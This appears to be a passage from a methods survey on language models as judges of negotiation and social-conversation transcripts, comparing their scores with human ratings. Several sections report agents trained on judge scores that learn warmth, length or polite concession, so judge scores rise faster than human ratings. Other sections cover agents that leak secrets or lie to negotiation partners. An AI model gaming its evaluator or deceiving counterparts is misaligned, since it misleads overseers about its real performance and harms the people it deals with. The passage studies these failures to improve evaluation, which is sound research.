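To score the chair seller's goal, a rater reads that the seller wants $90 and checks the final price. A rater scoring norms has no such target, and the examples that Zhou and colleagues showed the workers suggest how fine the judgments were. In one, a rater took off a little because Ethan kept negotiating after Ava had added food to the offer, when he should have given in out of respect. The researchers marked this as a good rating, since rudeness is a minor breach. In another, a rater gave Oliver −8 for taking more than his fair share of some possessions. The researchers marked this as a mistake, because −10 stands for a felony. Under these instructions, stubborn haggling and an unfair division both lower a character's score very little.

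GPT-4's published prompt contains no such examples. In it, GPT-4 is asked whether the character violated "any moral rules or laws", so ignoring rudeness would arguably be consistent with the instructions. This may be one reason GPT-4 was so lenient. For the three models that both GPT-4 and the workers rated, GPT-4's average scores for social rules ran from −0.07 to −0.11, while the workers' averages ran from −0.36 to −0.67.

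Scores this close together also lower the correlation, even when two raters agree about almost everyone. Suppose people judge that 5 out of 100 characters broke norms, and a model also flags 5, but only 2 of them are the same. People and model agree about 94 characters, but their verdicts correlate at only 0.37. Because so few characters are flagged, changing one or two verdicts can change the correlation a great deal.

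Something similar seems to have happened when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a detailed description of each part of each scale. The correlation for goals stayed at 0.71, but the correlation for social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59, which is hard to explain unless very few conversations determined the correlation.

The workers' high agreement on secrets and social rules has the same cause. Two people who give nearly everyone a zero will nearly always agree, and this version of kappa, unlike Cohen's, does not correct for how often they give that score. The correlation of 0.33 for social rules is therefore weak evidence either way about whether GPT-4 can recognise a breach. A better test would use conversations in which half the characters lie, bully or cheat.

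Relationship scores were more spread out, and GPT-4's correlation with the workers reached 0.56 even though the workers seldom chose the same band as each other. The workers may have differed mainly in how generously they scored, which lowers kappa but affects a correlation less. Of the seven results, this is the most encouraging for using a model to rate how a negotiator treated the other side.

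### Training an agent on GPT-4's scores

A rater that agrees well with people on existing conversations can become much less accurate once someone trains an agent to score highly with it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, found this when they used GPT-4's goal scores to improve Mistral-7B, a small open model. Their full method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote 100 new social tasks and acted out each one ten times, playing both characters.
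2. GPT-4 scored how well each character had achieved its goal. The researchers kept the better-scoring conversations for each task and trained Mistral-7B to imitate them.
3. The trained model acted out tasks with a copy of itself. GPT-4 scored these conversations too, and the model trained further on the top fifth.

In the test, each agent held 28 conversations on 14 hard tasks, always with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as its partner. A pool of 34 people rated each conversation twice, without knowing which character was the agent being tested. When two raters disagreed strongly, for instance by more than five points on goals, the researchers discarded the ratings and collected new ones. They did this for about a fifth of the data, so the human scores are more consistent than an ordinary panel's would be.

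| Agent | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Difference | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own best conversations only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Trained on GPT-4's best conversations only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then on its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

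GPT-4 gave the fully trained agent 5.71 and the GPT-4 agent 5.89, a gap of only 0.18 points. People gave them 4.29 and 5.25, a gap of 0.96 points, more than five times as large. Training did help the small model, raising people's scores for it by 1.40 points, but GPT-4's scores rose by 2.46 points, overstating the improvement by about three-quarters.

These figures are rough because each agent had only 28 conversations. The 0.96 could be due to chance (p = 0.21). On a larger set of 140 hard conversations, GPT-4 scored the trained agent 0.58 points below the GPT-4 agent, so the near-tie was partly due to chance in which 28 conversations were chosen. The column of differences is better evidence because GPT-4 and people rated the same conversations. GPT-4's scores exceeded people's by the most for the two agents trained on conversations that GPT-4 had both produced and selected.

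Selecting conversations by score favours those whose scores are too high by error. If each score is the conversation's true quality plus an error, and quality and error each account for half of the variance, then score and quality correlate at 0.71. The top fifth of conversations by score will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, with half of that difference, 0.7, coming from real quality and the rest from error.

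A rater's errors usually have a pattern that a model trained on the selected conversations can learn, whereas random errors would do little damage. If GPT-4 gives an extra point for warm, fluent replies whatever the outcome, the selected conversations will be warmer than average, and a model trained on them will learn to be warm. Its scores will then rise faster than its results improve. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and the crowd workers' can also fall. It was 0.58 for the fully trained agent, well below the 0.86 for the GPT-4 agent, though with so few conversations it is not clearly below the 0.73 and 0.76 for two other agents.

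Most of the overrating occurred when the small model imitated GPT-4's conversations. GPT-4 overrated the GPT-4 agent by only 0.64, so a preference for its own style seems unlikely to be the full explanation. The small model may have learned the style of GPT-4's successful conversations more than what made them succeed.

The scores that people gave the partner, GPT-3.5, fit this suspicion. GPT-3.5 scored 3.64 on its own goals when it faced the GPT-4 agent, well below its opponent. It scored 5.55 when it faced the fully trained agent, well above the agent's 4.29. Perhaps the trained agent conceded politely and GPT-4, as the rater, wrongly scored a friendly ending as success. Wang, Yu and colleagues offer a more favorable interpretation, that the two sides were more likely to reach an agreement that satisfied both. Nobody has tested which interpretation is right.

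GPT-4 was lenient about norms here too. For social rules, it took no points off three of the six agents in the study, while people took off an average of 0.34, 0.61 and 0.89 points for the same conversations. Only human ratings could expose GPT-4's mistakes here, whereas a written rule could expose GPT-3's mistakes in the earlier work that trained negotiators on its verdicts.

### Newer judges and training methods

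*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, both to help train an agent and to score its conversations. GPT-4o ranked the conversations much as people did but still scored them far too high. For training, GPT-4o estimated how much each remark in a finished conversation had contributed to the speaker's goal, to the relationship and to what the speaker learned. A second model learned to predict these estimates from the conversation so far, and its predictions became the proxy reward for the agent, which was based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

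GPT-4o's estimates were fairly close to human ones. Four people rated the remarks in 20 conversations, and the ratings of any two people correlated at 0.82 on average. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with each person's ratings at 0.71 on average.

Four members of the team scored the finished agents' goal completion on hard tasks, with 28 conversations per agent and two raters for each.

| How the agent was trained | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Difference | Correlation |
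|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded for goals, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

The correlation between the judge's scores and people's improved from 0.58 for the most heavily trained agent of 2024 to 0.87 for the best one here, but the judge's overrating did not shrink. For the SOTOPIA-π method it was 1.43 points, compared with 1.42 the year before, despite a new judge, a new base model and new raters. For the newest method it was 1.92. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. The judge is therefore more reliable than before for finding a single agent's better conversations, but measuring how much a new training method has helped still requires human raters.

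GPT-4o's averages are the same as those reported for the full set of hard conversations, but people rated only a sample, so some of the difference may come from the sample. With only 28 conversations per agent, the true gain in human ratings could also be considerably larger than 0.09.

Yu and colleagues conclude that their agent had not learned to exploit the judge, partly because four models besides GPT-4o, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, also scored it above the agent rewarded only for goals. Its lead ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 points across the five judges. This agreement rules out a quirk of GPT-4o alone, but models can share a bias, and all five scored the improvement as much larger than people did.

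Length may be one source of such a bias. The newest agent averaged 77 words per remark, compared with 52 for the agent rewarded only for goals and 36 for the SOTOPIA-π method. Human players in the original study averaged 17. Yu and colleagues regard the longer remarks as richer contributions.

In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent according to another model's verdicts. In early trials the agent wrote long answers without any better strategy, so they added a penalty for length. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge during training and GPT-4o for the final scores, which makes it harder for an agent to exploit the quirks of a single judge.

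In Wang, Li and colleagues' human test, three people compared conversations in pairs and preferred the new agent to three alternatives on goals, relationship and material benefits. This supports the ranking, but pairwise choices don't show whether GPT-4o's scores were too high. The scores depended heavily on the judge. On the hard tasks, the same agent received 7.31 from Claude Sonnet 4, 7.85 from GPT-4o and 8.58 from Llama 3.1, while the new training method added only 0.14 to 0.41 points over a standard one. Wang, Li and colleagues justify using GPT-4o by citing a 2023 finding of agreement with people, but that finding was for GPT-4. They acknowledge that the other two judges had no such validation on this benchmark.

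An agent can also raise its goal score while following norms less closely. On the full set of tasks, GPT-4o gave Yu and colleagues' best agent an average score of −0.61 for keeping secrets, compared with −0.09 for that agent's model before reinforcement learning. The original GPT-4 had scored secret-keeping too leniently, and if GPT-4o does too, the agent leaked more than its score suggests.

Researchers still use the seven dimensions in 2026. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) focuses on goals and the average of all seven. *SocialGym* (2026) checks a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, against game results instead of people. In 18 competitive games, the judge gave the higher score to the more successful player in 92.5% of 15,501 pairs, with ties counting as half. This is easier than rating a negotiator's manner because the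 transcripts included the results.

Even without the goal scores, ten models' average scores correlated at 0.95 with their ratings from wins and losses. This may well be because stronger models are better at everything, but a judge that knows who won may also rate the winner's conduct more highly. The scores for social rules were almost all zero because deception within a game did not count as a breach, so they could not distinguish players who lied from honest ones.

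## Deference, boldness and caution rated by 151 people and three models

Contreras had people and models rate how deferential, bold and guarded chatbots were when they answered everyday questions. These traits are closer to stubbornness than any of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, though the chatbots were not negotiating.

Contreras put 20 questions to 25 language models from 17 developers, five times each, producing the 2,500 answers. In one question, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. In another, the user has decided to leave college with one semester to go and asks if that is a good move. Three leading models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the answers. None rated answers from its own developer's models, because judges may give higher scores to models from their own family. The 300 answers that the 151 people rated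 covered every model, every question and the full range of the judges' scores.

People and judges rated the same five statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table's middle two columns cover single answers, and the last two cover each model's average.

| Trait | What the statement claimed about the answer | Reliability of people's average, one answer | Agreement of people and judges, one answer (ICC) | Correlation of people and judges, model averages | Reliability of people's model averages |
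|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | It held back from engaging fully | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness | It addressed the user's specific situation | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Boldness | It took an original approach | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | It gave more information than the user asked for | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Deference | It deferred to the user and offered no judgment of its own | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

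On single answers, the correlation between people's and judges' ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this difference. It limited the correlation to about √0.20 = 0.45 for deference and √0.43 = 0.66 for guardedness, so the judges reached less than a third of the maximum for deference and about nine-tenths for guardedness. The judges also agreed less with one another about deference, where pairs of judges correlated at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.83 for guardedness.

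### Why averages agree better than single answers

When Contreras averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, the mean correlation between people and judges rose to 0.51, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. Each model's human average came from about 37 ratings. Averaging reduces the influence of raters' personal deviations, as in a panel, and of quirks in single questions and answers, so the averages better reflect each model's lasting tendency.

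A single rating carries little signal. The average of 37 deference ratings has a reliability of 0.31, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies that any two ratings of the same model correlate at only about 0.01. For guardedness, the correlation is 0.04. Raising the reliability for deference to 0.80 would take about 330 ratings per model.

The judges reached between 78% and 95% of the ceiling for model averages on four of the traits, but only 45% on deference. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 models. The 95% interval for deference runs from −0.21 to 0.59, so the judges may have been anywhere from useless to fairly good at rating it.

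When Contreras averaged the judges' scores over only the 300 answers that people had also rated, the correlations rose to 0.38 for deference and 0.78 for guardedness. This is probably partly because people and judges were reacting to the same answers. The 300 answers were also chosen to have a wide spread of judges' scores, which raises the correlations.

Judges like these could therefore be useful for ranking 25 bargaining agents by how guarded they are. The single-answer figures, which are lower, are the relevant ones for training an agent on a verdict after every negotiation.

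### What counted as deference

Contreras's full statement was "The AI deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment." None of the 20 questions set the model's interests against the user's, so the models had nothing to concede. In a negotiation, yielding means accepting worse terms, and people can do that while still arguing. The bicycle buyer offered a judgment by pointing out the worn tyres, then paid the full price. By Contreras's statement, the buyer was not very deferential, even though they gave way completely on price.

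The statement also combines two things that don't always occur together. A model that warns that boiling will ruin the steak and then explains how to boil it has both offered a judgment and deferred. Contreras suspects that the judges disagreed because what counts as deferring depends on unstated conversational norms. Stubbornness in a simple sale may be easier to rate than deference, because concessions on price can be counted.

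Agreement was better on a narrower question about a similar trait. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 rated how much a chatbot flattered and agreed with the user in 10,019 conversations, and research assistants rated 160 of them. Claude's ratings correlated with a single research assistant's at least as strongly as two research assistants' ratings did with each other. The comparison is fair because both correlations are with one person's ratings.

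### Concrete and abstract traits elsewhere

Agreement in Contreras's study was highest for guardedness, where a rater can often point to something the answer left out. The contrast between concrete and abstract traits is sharper in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared human and model ratings of persuasive conversations. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91 for calls to action, 0.88 for named sources and numbers, and 0.74 for offering concrete alternatives and compromises, the category nearest to bargaining. The correlation was 0.29 for collaborative framing and 0.11 for "hedging and tradeoffs".

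When the researchers read the conversations behind that last figure, they found that the human rater had mostly looked for uncertain language and the model for trade-offs, both of which fit the label. Some of the models' apparent trouble with abstract traits may therefore come from badly defined questions, and better definitions would help human raters too. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), models agreed least with people on the two aspects of empathy on which people agreed least with each other.

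Assertive wording is easy for a language model to rate. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive a text sounded. On short texts, its scores correlated at 0.88 with averaged human ratings. The prompt gave the model a human standard to follow, in the form of example phrases with scores taken from research on how people perceive them. The scores measure only wording, so they could miss the stubbornness of a seller who refuses every offer in hesitant language.

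Models can rate broad traits well if the differences are large enough. In *PERSONA* (2026), researchers turned ten personality traits up or down inside a language model, and two AI judges' ratings of the resulting text correlated at more than 0.87 with three experts' average ratings on every trait. Contreras's 25 models had not been pushed to extremes, and their differences were harder to see. The pattern is similar for faces. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, ChatGPT agreed with people slightly less about dominance and trustworthiness than about other traits, especially when people saw little difference between two faces.

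There is little evidence on ratings of dominance in negotiation itself. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for bargaining agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for dominance, and one of the researchers rated a subset as a check. In negotiations over several issues that ended in a deal, agents with more dominant instructions earned more points. This suggests the scores captured something real, but with only one human rater, the study can't show how much people would disagree about dominance. GPT-4.5 also rated only the instructions, not the negotiations, so an agent told to be ruthless counted as dominant even if it gave in.

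### Errors that synthetic raters share

Contreras also had each of the 25 models rate 300 statements about its own behaviour, 30 times over. These self-descriptions hardly predicted how people rated the models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.09. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.18 with people's ratings but at 0.53 with the judges' ratings. The judges looked sound on this trait by the usual check of agreement with people, with a correlation of 0.59, but a researcher who relied on them alone would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

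One explanation is that the judges and the self-descriptions have something in common that people's ratings lack. Contreras compared the correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 using Steiger's test, which is designed for two correlations that share a measure, and found p = 0.04. This is weak evidence because there were five traits to choose from, and the result would not be significant after correcting for five tests. Contreras also corrected for noise in the human ratings, which raised 0.18 to 0.26, so noise explains some of the gap.

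The other test starts from the simpler idea that all three measures reflect one quality and nothing else in common. Let a, b and c be the correlations of the self-descriptions, the judges and the people with that quality, none of them negative. Then:

self-descriptions with people = a·c

(self-descriptions with judges) × (judges with people) = (a·b)(b·c) = b²·a·c

Since b² is at most 1, the first correlation should be no smaller than the product on the second line. The product is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3, but the observed correlation is 0.18. This seems to contradict the simple idea, though chance could explain the difference, since its 95% interval with 25 models runs from −0.36 to +0.07. An earlier version of the analysis ruled out the simple idea, but after Contreras corrected a mistake in how the questionnaire was scored, the evidence against it is only suggestive.

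The correlation of 0.53 rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these don't explain whatever the judges may share with the self-descriptions. Contreras proposes that both reflect a standard, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support, found that when AI judges disagreed with people about which of two replies was better, the judges tended to favour warm replies that had little to do with what the person had said. That preference would fit Contreras's proposal.

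Comparing several judges would not reveal such a preference. Suppose that 40% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from the quality people see, 40% from an error all the judges share, and 20% from errors of their own. Any two judges then correlate at 0.80, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.92, which looks excellent. But one judge correlates with the human consensus at only √0.40 = 0.63. Averaging three raises this to 0.68, and no number of judges could raise it above 0.71, because averaging removes only the errors that the judges don't share.

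In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items with known answers, and their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

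Models can agree closely with one another without sharing an error, because their ratings may simply be less noisy than people's. In *HEART*, model judges agreed with one another on 86% of comparisons and with people on 79%, about as often as people agreed among themselves. Noise in the human answers could produce those figures, but it can't easily explain the result in *The Art of Audience Engagement* (2025), where 60 people and several models rated 24 scientific talks. Ratings were highly consistent among the models (0.93) and among people (0.92 and 0.86 in two groups). With that little noise, the correlation between models and people could have been as high as about 0.9, but it was 0.69.

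Using a different kind of automated judge, such as a decision model, may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models with language models and found that both made many of the same mistakes. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made with confidence.

When a language model judges another model's work, shared errors also inflate the measured accuracy, because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same wrong answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

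Comparison with people can also support the models' ratings. *Stable Personas* (2026) had three models rate signs of ADHD in texts written by simulated people, then checked 20 of the texts against human experts in case the models agreed only because they shared a bias. The models' average ratings closely matched the experts' (ICC 0.95), though with so few texts the interval extended down to 0.57. The study had assigned most of these simulated people low, moderate or high ADHD, so the differences were again easy to see.

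### Word count as a substitute for judgment

In Contreras's study, the judges' average verbosity score for a model correlated at 0.87 with the average number of words in its answers. For people, the correlation was 0.44. Verbosity was defined as giving more information than the user wanted, which depends on the question as well as the length. Contreras concludes that the judges scored verbosity almost entirely by length, while people gave length moderate weight.

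Word count accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the judges' verbosity scores. The contrast with people is less certain, because people's average verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for that raises their correlation with word count from 0.44 to about 0.79. Word count was also a reasonable guide to verbosity here, because all 25 models answered the same questions, and a model that wrote much more than the others probably gave more than users had asked for.

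Message length would mislead a judge when it varies for reasons unrelated to stubbornness. A judge that took length as a sign of engagement would rate a seller who turns down every offer in 80 courteous words as less stubborn than one who just repeats the price, even though the first seller has conceded no more.

The judges relied on length for only some traits. Their responsiveness ratings of single answers had a correlation of just 0.13 with word count, compared with 0.23 for people's ratings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, also found very little bias towards longer answers when a judge chose the better of two. This somewhat eases the concern raised by the *Sotopia-RL* experiments, in which GPT-4o overrated long-winded agents. However, GPT-4o scored those conversations one at a time, and a judge may rely more on length when it has no second answer to compare.

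## Judging honesty and reputation in negotiation transcripts

Researchers can check whether a negotiator lied if they know what the negotiator knew. They have no comparable way to check deference or boldness. Suppose the bicycle buyer, who would have paid €220, had told the seller that €170 was all they could afford. A rater who has seen the buyer's private limit can mark this as a lie, but it looks like an ordinary offer to someone who has only the conversation.

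In an experiment, the researchers write the private facts themselves and can show them to the rater. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *PieArena*, using a benchmark adapted from business-school exercises. Thirteen language models negotiated against one another over a job offer, the price of a service and a licensing deal. Other language models then judged the transcripts for lies and reputation.

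The lie judge received both sides' private instructions and had to quote and explain every lie. Only concrete false claims counted, such as an invented boss who forbids a discount or a misstated budget, not vague phrases like "budget is tight". The reputation judge scored each side from 0 to 100 on each of integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and the average was the side's reputation. The bicycle seller would lose points for collaboration, because the prompt penalises repeated refusals without explanation. The buyer's false limit of €170 might not lower the buyer's score, since the reputation judge did not receive the private instructions.

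*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes *KnownLieBench*, a test of customer-service agents with stricter rules of evidence. The agent must first show, by answering a neutral question, that it knows what the customer is owed. A program then discards any lie the judge reports if the supporting quotation is not in the transcript. This removes invented quotations, but the judge can still misread a real one.

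### Two annotators and eight judges

Two people practised with the scoring rules and then independently scored 96 of the *PieArena* transcripts. Their lie counts correlated at 0.64 and their reputation scores at 0.76. Eight models from six companies scored the same transcripts, and the table shows how each model's scores correlated with the average of the two people's scores.

| Judge | Reputation | Lie counts |
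|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.726 | 0.720 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.694 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.667 | 0.561 |
| GPT-5 | 0.663 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.611 | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.602 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.552 | 0.723 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.542 | 0.526 |

The human raters agreed less about lies than about reputation, even though lies had a written definition and a record to check against. This may be partly because averaging five scores removes some noise from the reputation ratings, while lie counts differ whenever two raters divide the same false story into different numbers of claims.

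GPT-5's correlation of 0.755 is higher than the annotators' 0.64, but the comparison favors GPT-5 because only its figure is a correlation with an average. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4's apparent lead over people in rating programmers' notes on code changes shrank once the researchers also compared individual people with the pooled ratings.

The Spearman–Brown formula allows a fairer comparison. The average of the two annotators has a reliability of 2(0.64)/(1 + 0.64) = 0.78 for lies and 0.86 for reputation. A third, equally reliable annotator would therefore correlate with that average at about √(0.64 × 0.78) = 0.71 for lies and √(0.76 × 0.86) = 0.81 for reputation. By this measure, GPT-5 was equivalent to about one and a half annotators at counting lies, while GPT-5.2, the best model at judging reputation, was equivalent to only about half an annotator.

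The eight judges agreed poorly about lies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. Zhu and colleagues consider this normal for subjective judgments. A simpler explanation is that three of the eight were bad at the task. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second at judging reputation but sixth at judging lies, so how well a model judges one quality is a poor predictor of how well it judges another. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges' rankings shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

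Pooling the three scenarios may also have raised the correlations. GPT-5 counted about 47 lies per 100 messages from OpenAI's o4-mini-high in price haggling and 6 in the other scenarios. A judge that rated all price haggling as less honest would correlate somewhat with the annotators, even if it could not tell an honest haggler from a dishonest one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured such an effect in chatbot answers. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

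### Picking the best judge on the same transcripts

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to count lies and GPT-5.2 to score reputation throughout the benchmark, because each had the highest correlation with the annotators on its task. Many of the benchmark's results depend on these two choices, including the finding that negotiators who lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the gains.

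The correlations of 0.755 and 0.726 probably overstate the chosen judges' accuracy somewhat. Any correlation on 96 transcripts depends partly on chance, and the highest of eight was probably raised by it. The same judges' correlations should therefore be somewhat lower on new transcripts.

The eight judges' reputation correlations average 0.63. If every judge had a true correlation of 0.63 and chance affected each one independently, the best of the eight would still score about 0.71 on average, close to GPT-5.2's 0.726. The real inflation from picking the best judge is smaller than in this worst case, because the judges scored the same transcripts and were compared with the same two people, so much of the chance variation was shared. For lies, the gap between the top three judges and the bottom three is far too large to be chance, but the top three are practically tied.

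Researchers can easily fix this by using half of the transcripts to choose the judge and the other half to report its correlation, or by having the annotators score some new transcripts after the judge is chosen.

### Judges that score their own family

Several judges came from the same companies as the negotiators, and a judge might favour models from its own company even without seeing their names. Zhu and colleagues tested for this by comparing each judge's scores for those models with the other judges' scores for the same models, adjusting for how strict each judge was overall.

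The judges did not consistently favour models from their own family. The GPT judges gave GPT models 0.013 more for reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, but counted 6 more lies per 100 messages. The Claude judge gave Claude models 0.013 less for reputation but counted 3 fewer lies. The Grok judge counted 8 fewer lies for Grok models. When Zhu and colleagues ranked the 13 models again without same-family scores, no model moved by more than two places.

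They call these effects small, which is true of the rankings but less true of the scores. Six lies per 100 messages is nearly a fifth of the 34 that GPT-5 counted for GPT-5.2. In reputation, GPT-5 scored 0.641 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.632, a smaller difference than the bonus GPT judges gave to models from their own family. The new rankings also averaged the scores of all eight judges, with at most two from any family. Each of the benchmark's published scores comes from a single GPT judge, so that judge's bias isn't averaged out.

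### One human rater and twenty trials

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied whether bargaining agents deceive each other when one side knows more. The agents in the main experiments haggled over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. GPT-5.2 was given both sides' true price limits and rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. GPT-5.2 also rated the other side's credulity, or how readily it believed its opponent.

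As a check, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 rated 640 of the trials. They agreed with each other about honesty more than either agreed with GPT-5.2, which rarely rated anything as an outright lie. GPT-5.2 gave 3% of sellers a score of 0, compared with 13% for GLM 5.2 and 25% for Claude Fable 5.

GPT-5.2 also seemed to favour itself. Claude Fable 5 rated the seller's honesty 0.29 points lower than GPT-5.2 did when GPT-5.2 played the seller, but 0.19 points higher when a small Qwen model played the seller. In *PieArena*, by contrast, the GPT judges had been harsher on lies told by GPT models.

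One of the authors then rated 20 trials without seeing the models' scores, producing 52 ratings of honesty and credulity.

| Judge | Same score as the human | Within one point | Human's average score minus the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 88% | −0.19 |
| GLM 5.2 | 44% | 79% | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 69% | −0.63 |

The human was stricter than all three judges, and the study's main judge did worst. The researchers chose 15 of the 20 trials because the judges disagreed about them, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 is right on an ordinary trial. Across all the experiments, GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 gave the same score 55% to 76% of the time, depending on what they were rating.

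The pilot is better suited to showing which judge a person agrees with when the judges disagree. On the 12 trials where GPT-5.2 differed from both other judges by at least two points, the human gave the same score as Claude Fable 5 on nine (75%) and as GPT-5.2 on two (17%). If the human had been equally likely to agree with either judge, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, though Miceli-Barone and colleagues call the direction unambiguous. They acknowledge that a single rater who is also an author may be biased. Another rater might well draw the line between misleading and lying somewhere else.

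The study's conclusions about averages are better supported. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 both rated the trials in all 16 experiments, and their rankings of the experiments by average honesty correlated at 0.98. Both judges rated an agent as less honest after it was trained to make more money. That training rewarded profit rather than the judge's scores, so unlike the training in *SOTOPIA-π*, it gave the agent no incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. The two judges could still share an error that only additional human ratings would reveal.

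### Offsets in both directions

Lowering every model's scores a little would be a mistake, because human raters are sometimes more lenient than models. The human was stricter than the models here, and crowd workers were mostly stricter than GPT-4 about social conversations, but a study of mediation found the opposite. In *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), AI mediators stepped into simulated negotiations between several parties. GPT-4.1 scored the mediators' remarks from 1 to 5 on how well they dealt with misunderstandings, emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. Three students rated a sample with 587 such scores, and on average they were about half a point more lenient than GPT-4.1.

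The honesty and mediation scales both span four points. GPT-5.2 scored honesty 0.63 points too high, but a researcher who subtracted 0.63 from the mediators' scores to correct for this would increase an underestimate of half a point to 1.1 points.

Even the offset between two judges can reverse. GLM 5.2 gave scores that averaged 0.21 points lower than GPT-5.2's on the 20 trials in the bargaining pilot, but its honesty scores were 0.05 to 0.25 points higher in most conditions of the full experiments. Researchers therefore have to measure the offset again whenever the judge, scale or kind of transcript changes.

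Some common ways of reporting agreement don't show the offset at all. Liu and colleagues grouped the mediation scores into low, medium and high, and found that people and GPT-4.1 agreed 90% of the time. But GPT-4.1's average scores for the mediators were mostly between 4.2 and 4.5, so most ratings were probably in the top group. If people and the model each put 90% of their ratings there and split the rest evenly between the other two groups, they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

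*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek-V3's ratings of 200 simulated debt-collection conversations with those of five people with financial experience. They rated the debtor's satisfaction, emotional support and the collector's communication. Nearly 73% of the model's scores were within one standard deviation of the people's, and the people agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.566). Yang and colleagues do not specify which standard deviation they used. If it was the spread of people's scores across conversations, and those scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, a model that gave every conversation the average score would reach about 68%. The figure also doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3 was too generous or too harsh. A language model played the debtors, so researchers couldn't ask them how they felt, as they can with human negotiators.

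### How precise a small sample is

The usual way to find the margin of error of a correlation r is Fisher's transformation, which converts it to a number z whose error is nearly the same for any r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n items

GPT-5.2 achieved a correlation of about 0.73 for reputation, and a correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a z of 0.929. With 96 transcripts, the 95% interval for z is 0.929 ± 1.96/√93, or 0.725 to 1.132, which converts back to correlations of 0.62 to 0.81. With 20 transcripts, the interval is 0.929 ± 1.96/√17, which converts to correlations of 0.42 to 0.89.

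| Transcripts | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 to 0.89 |
| 96 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
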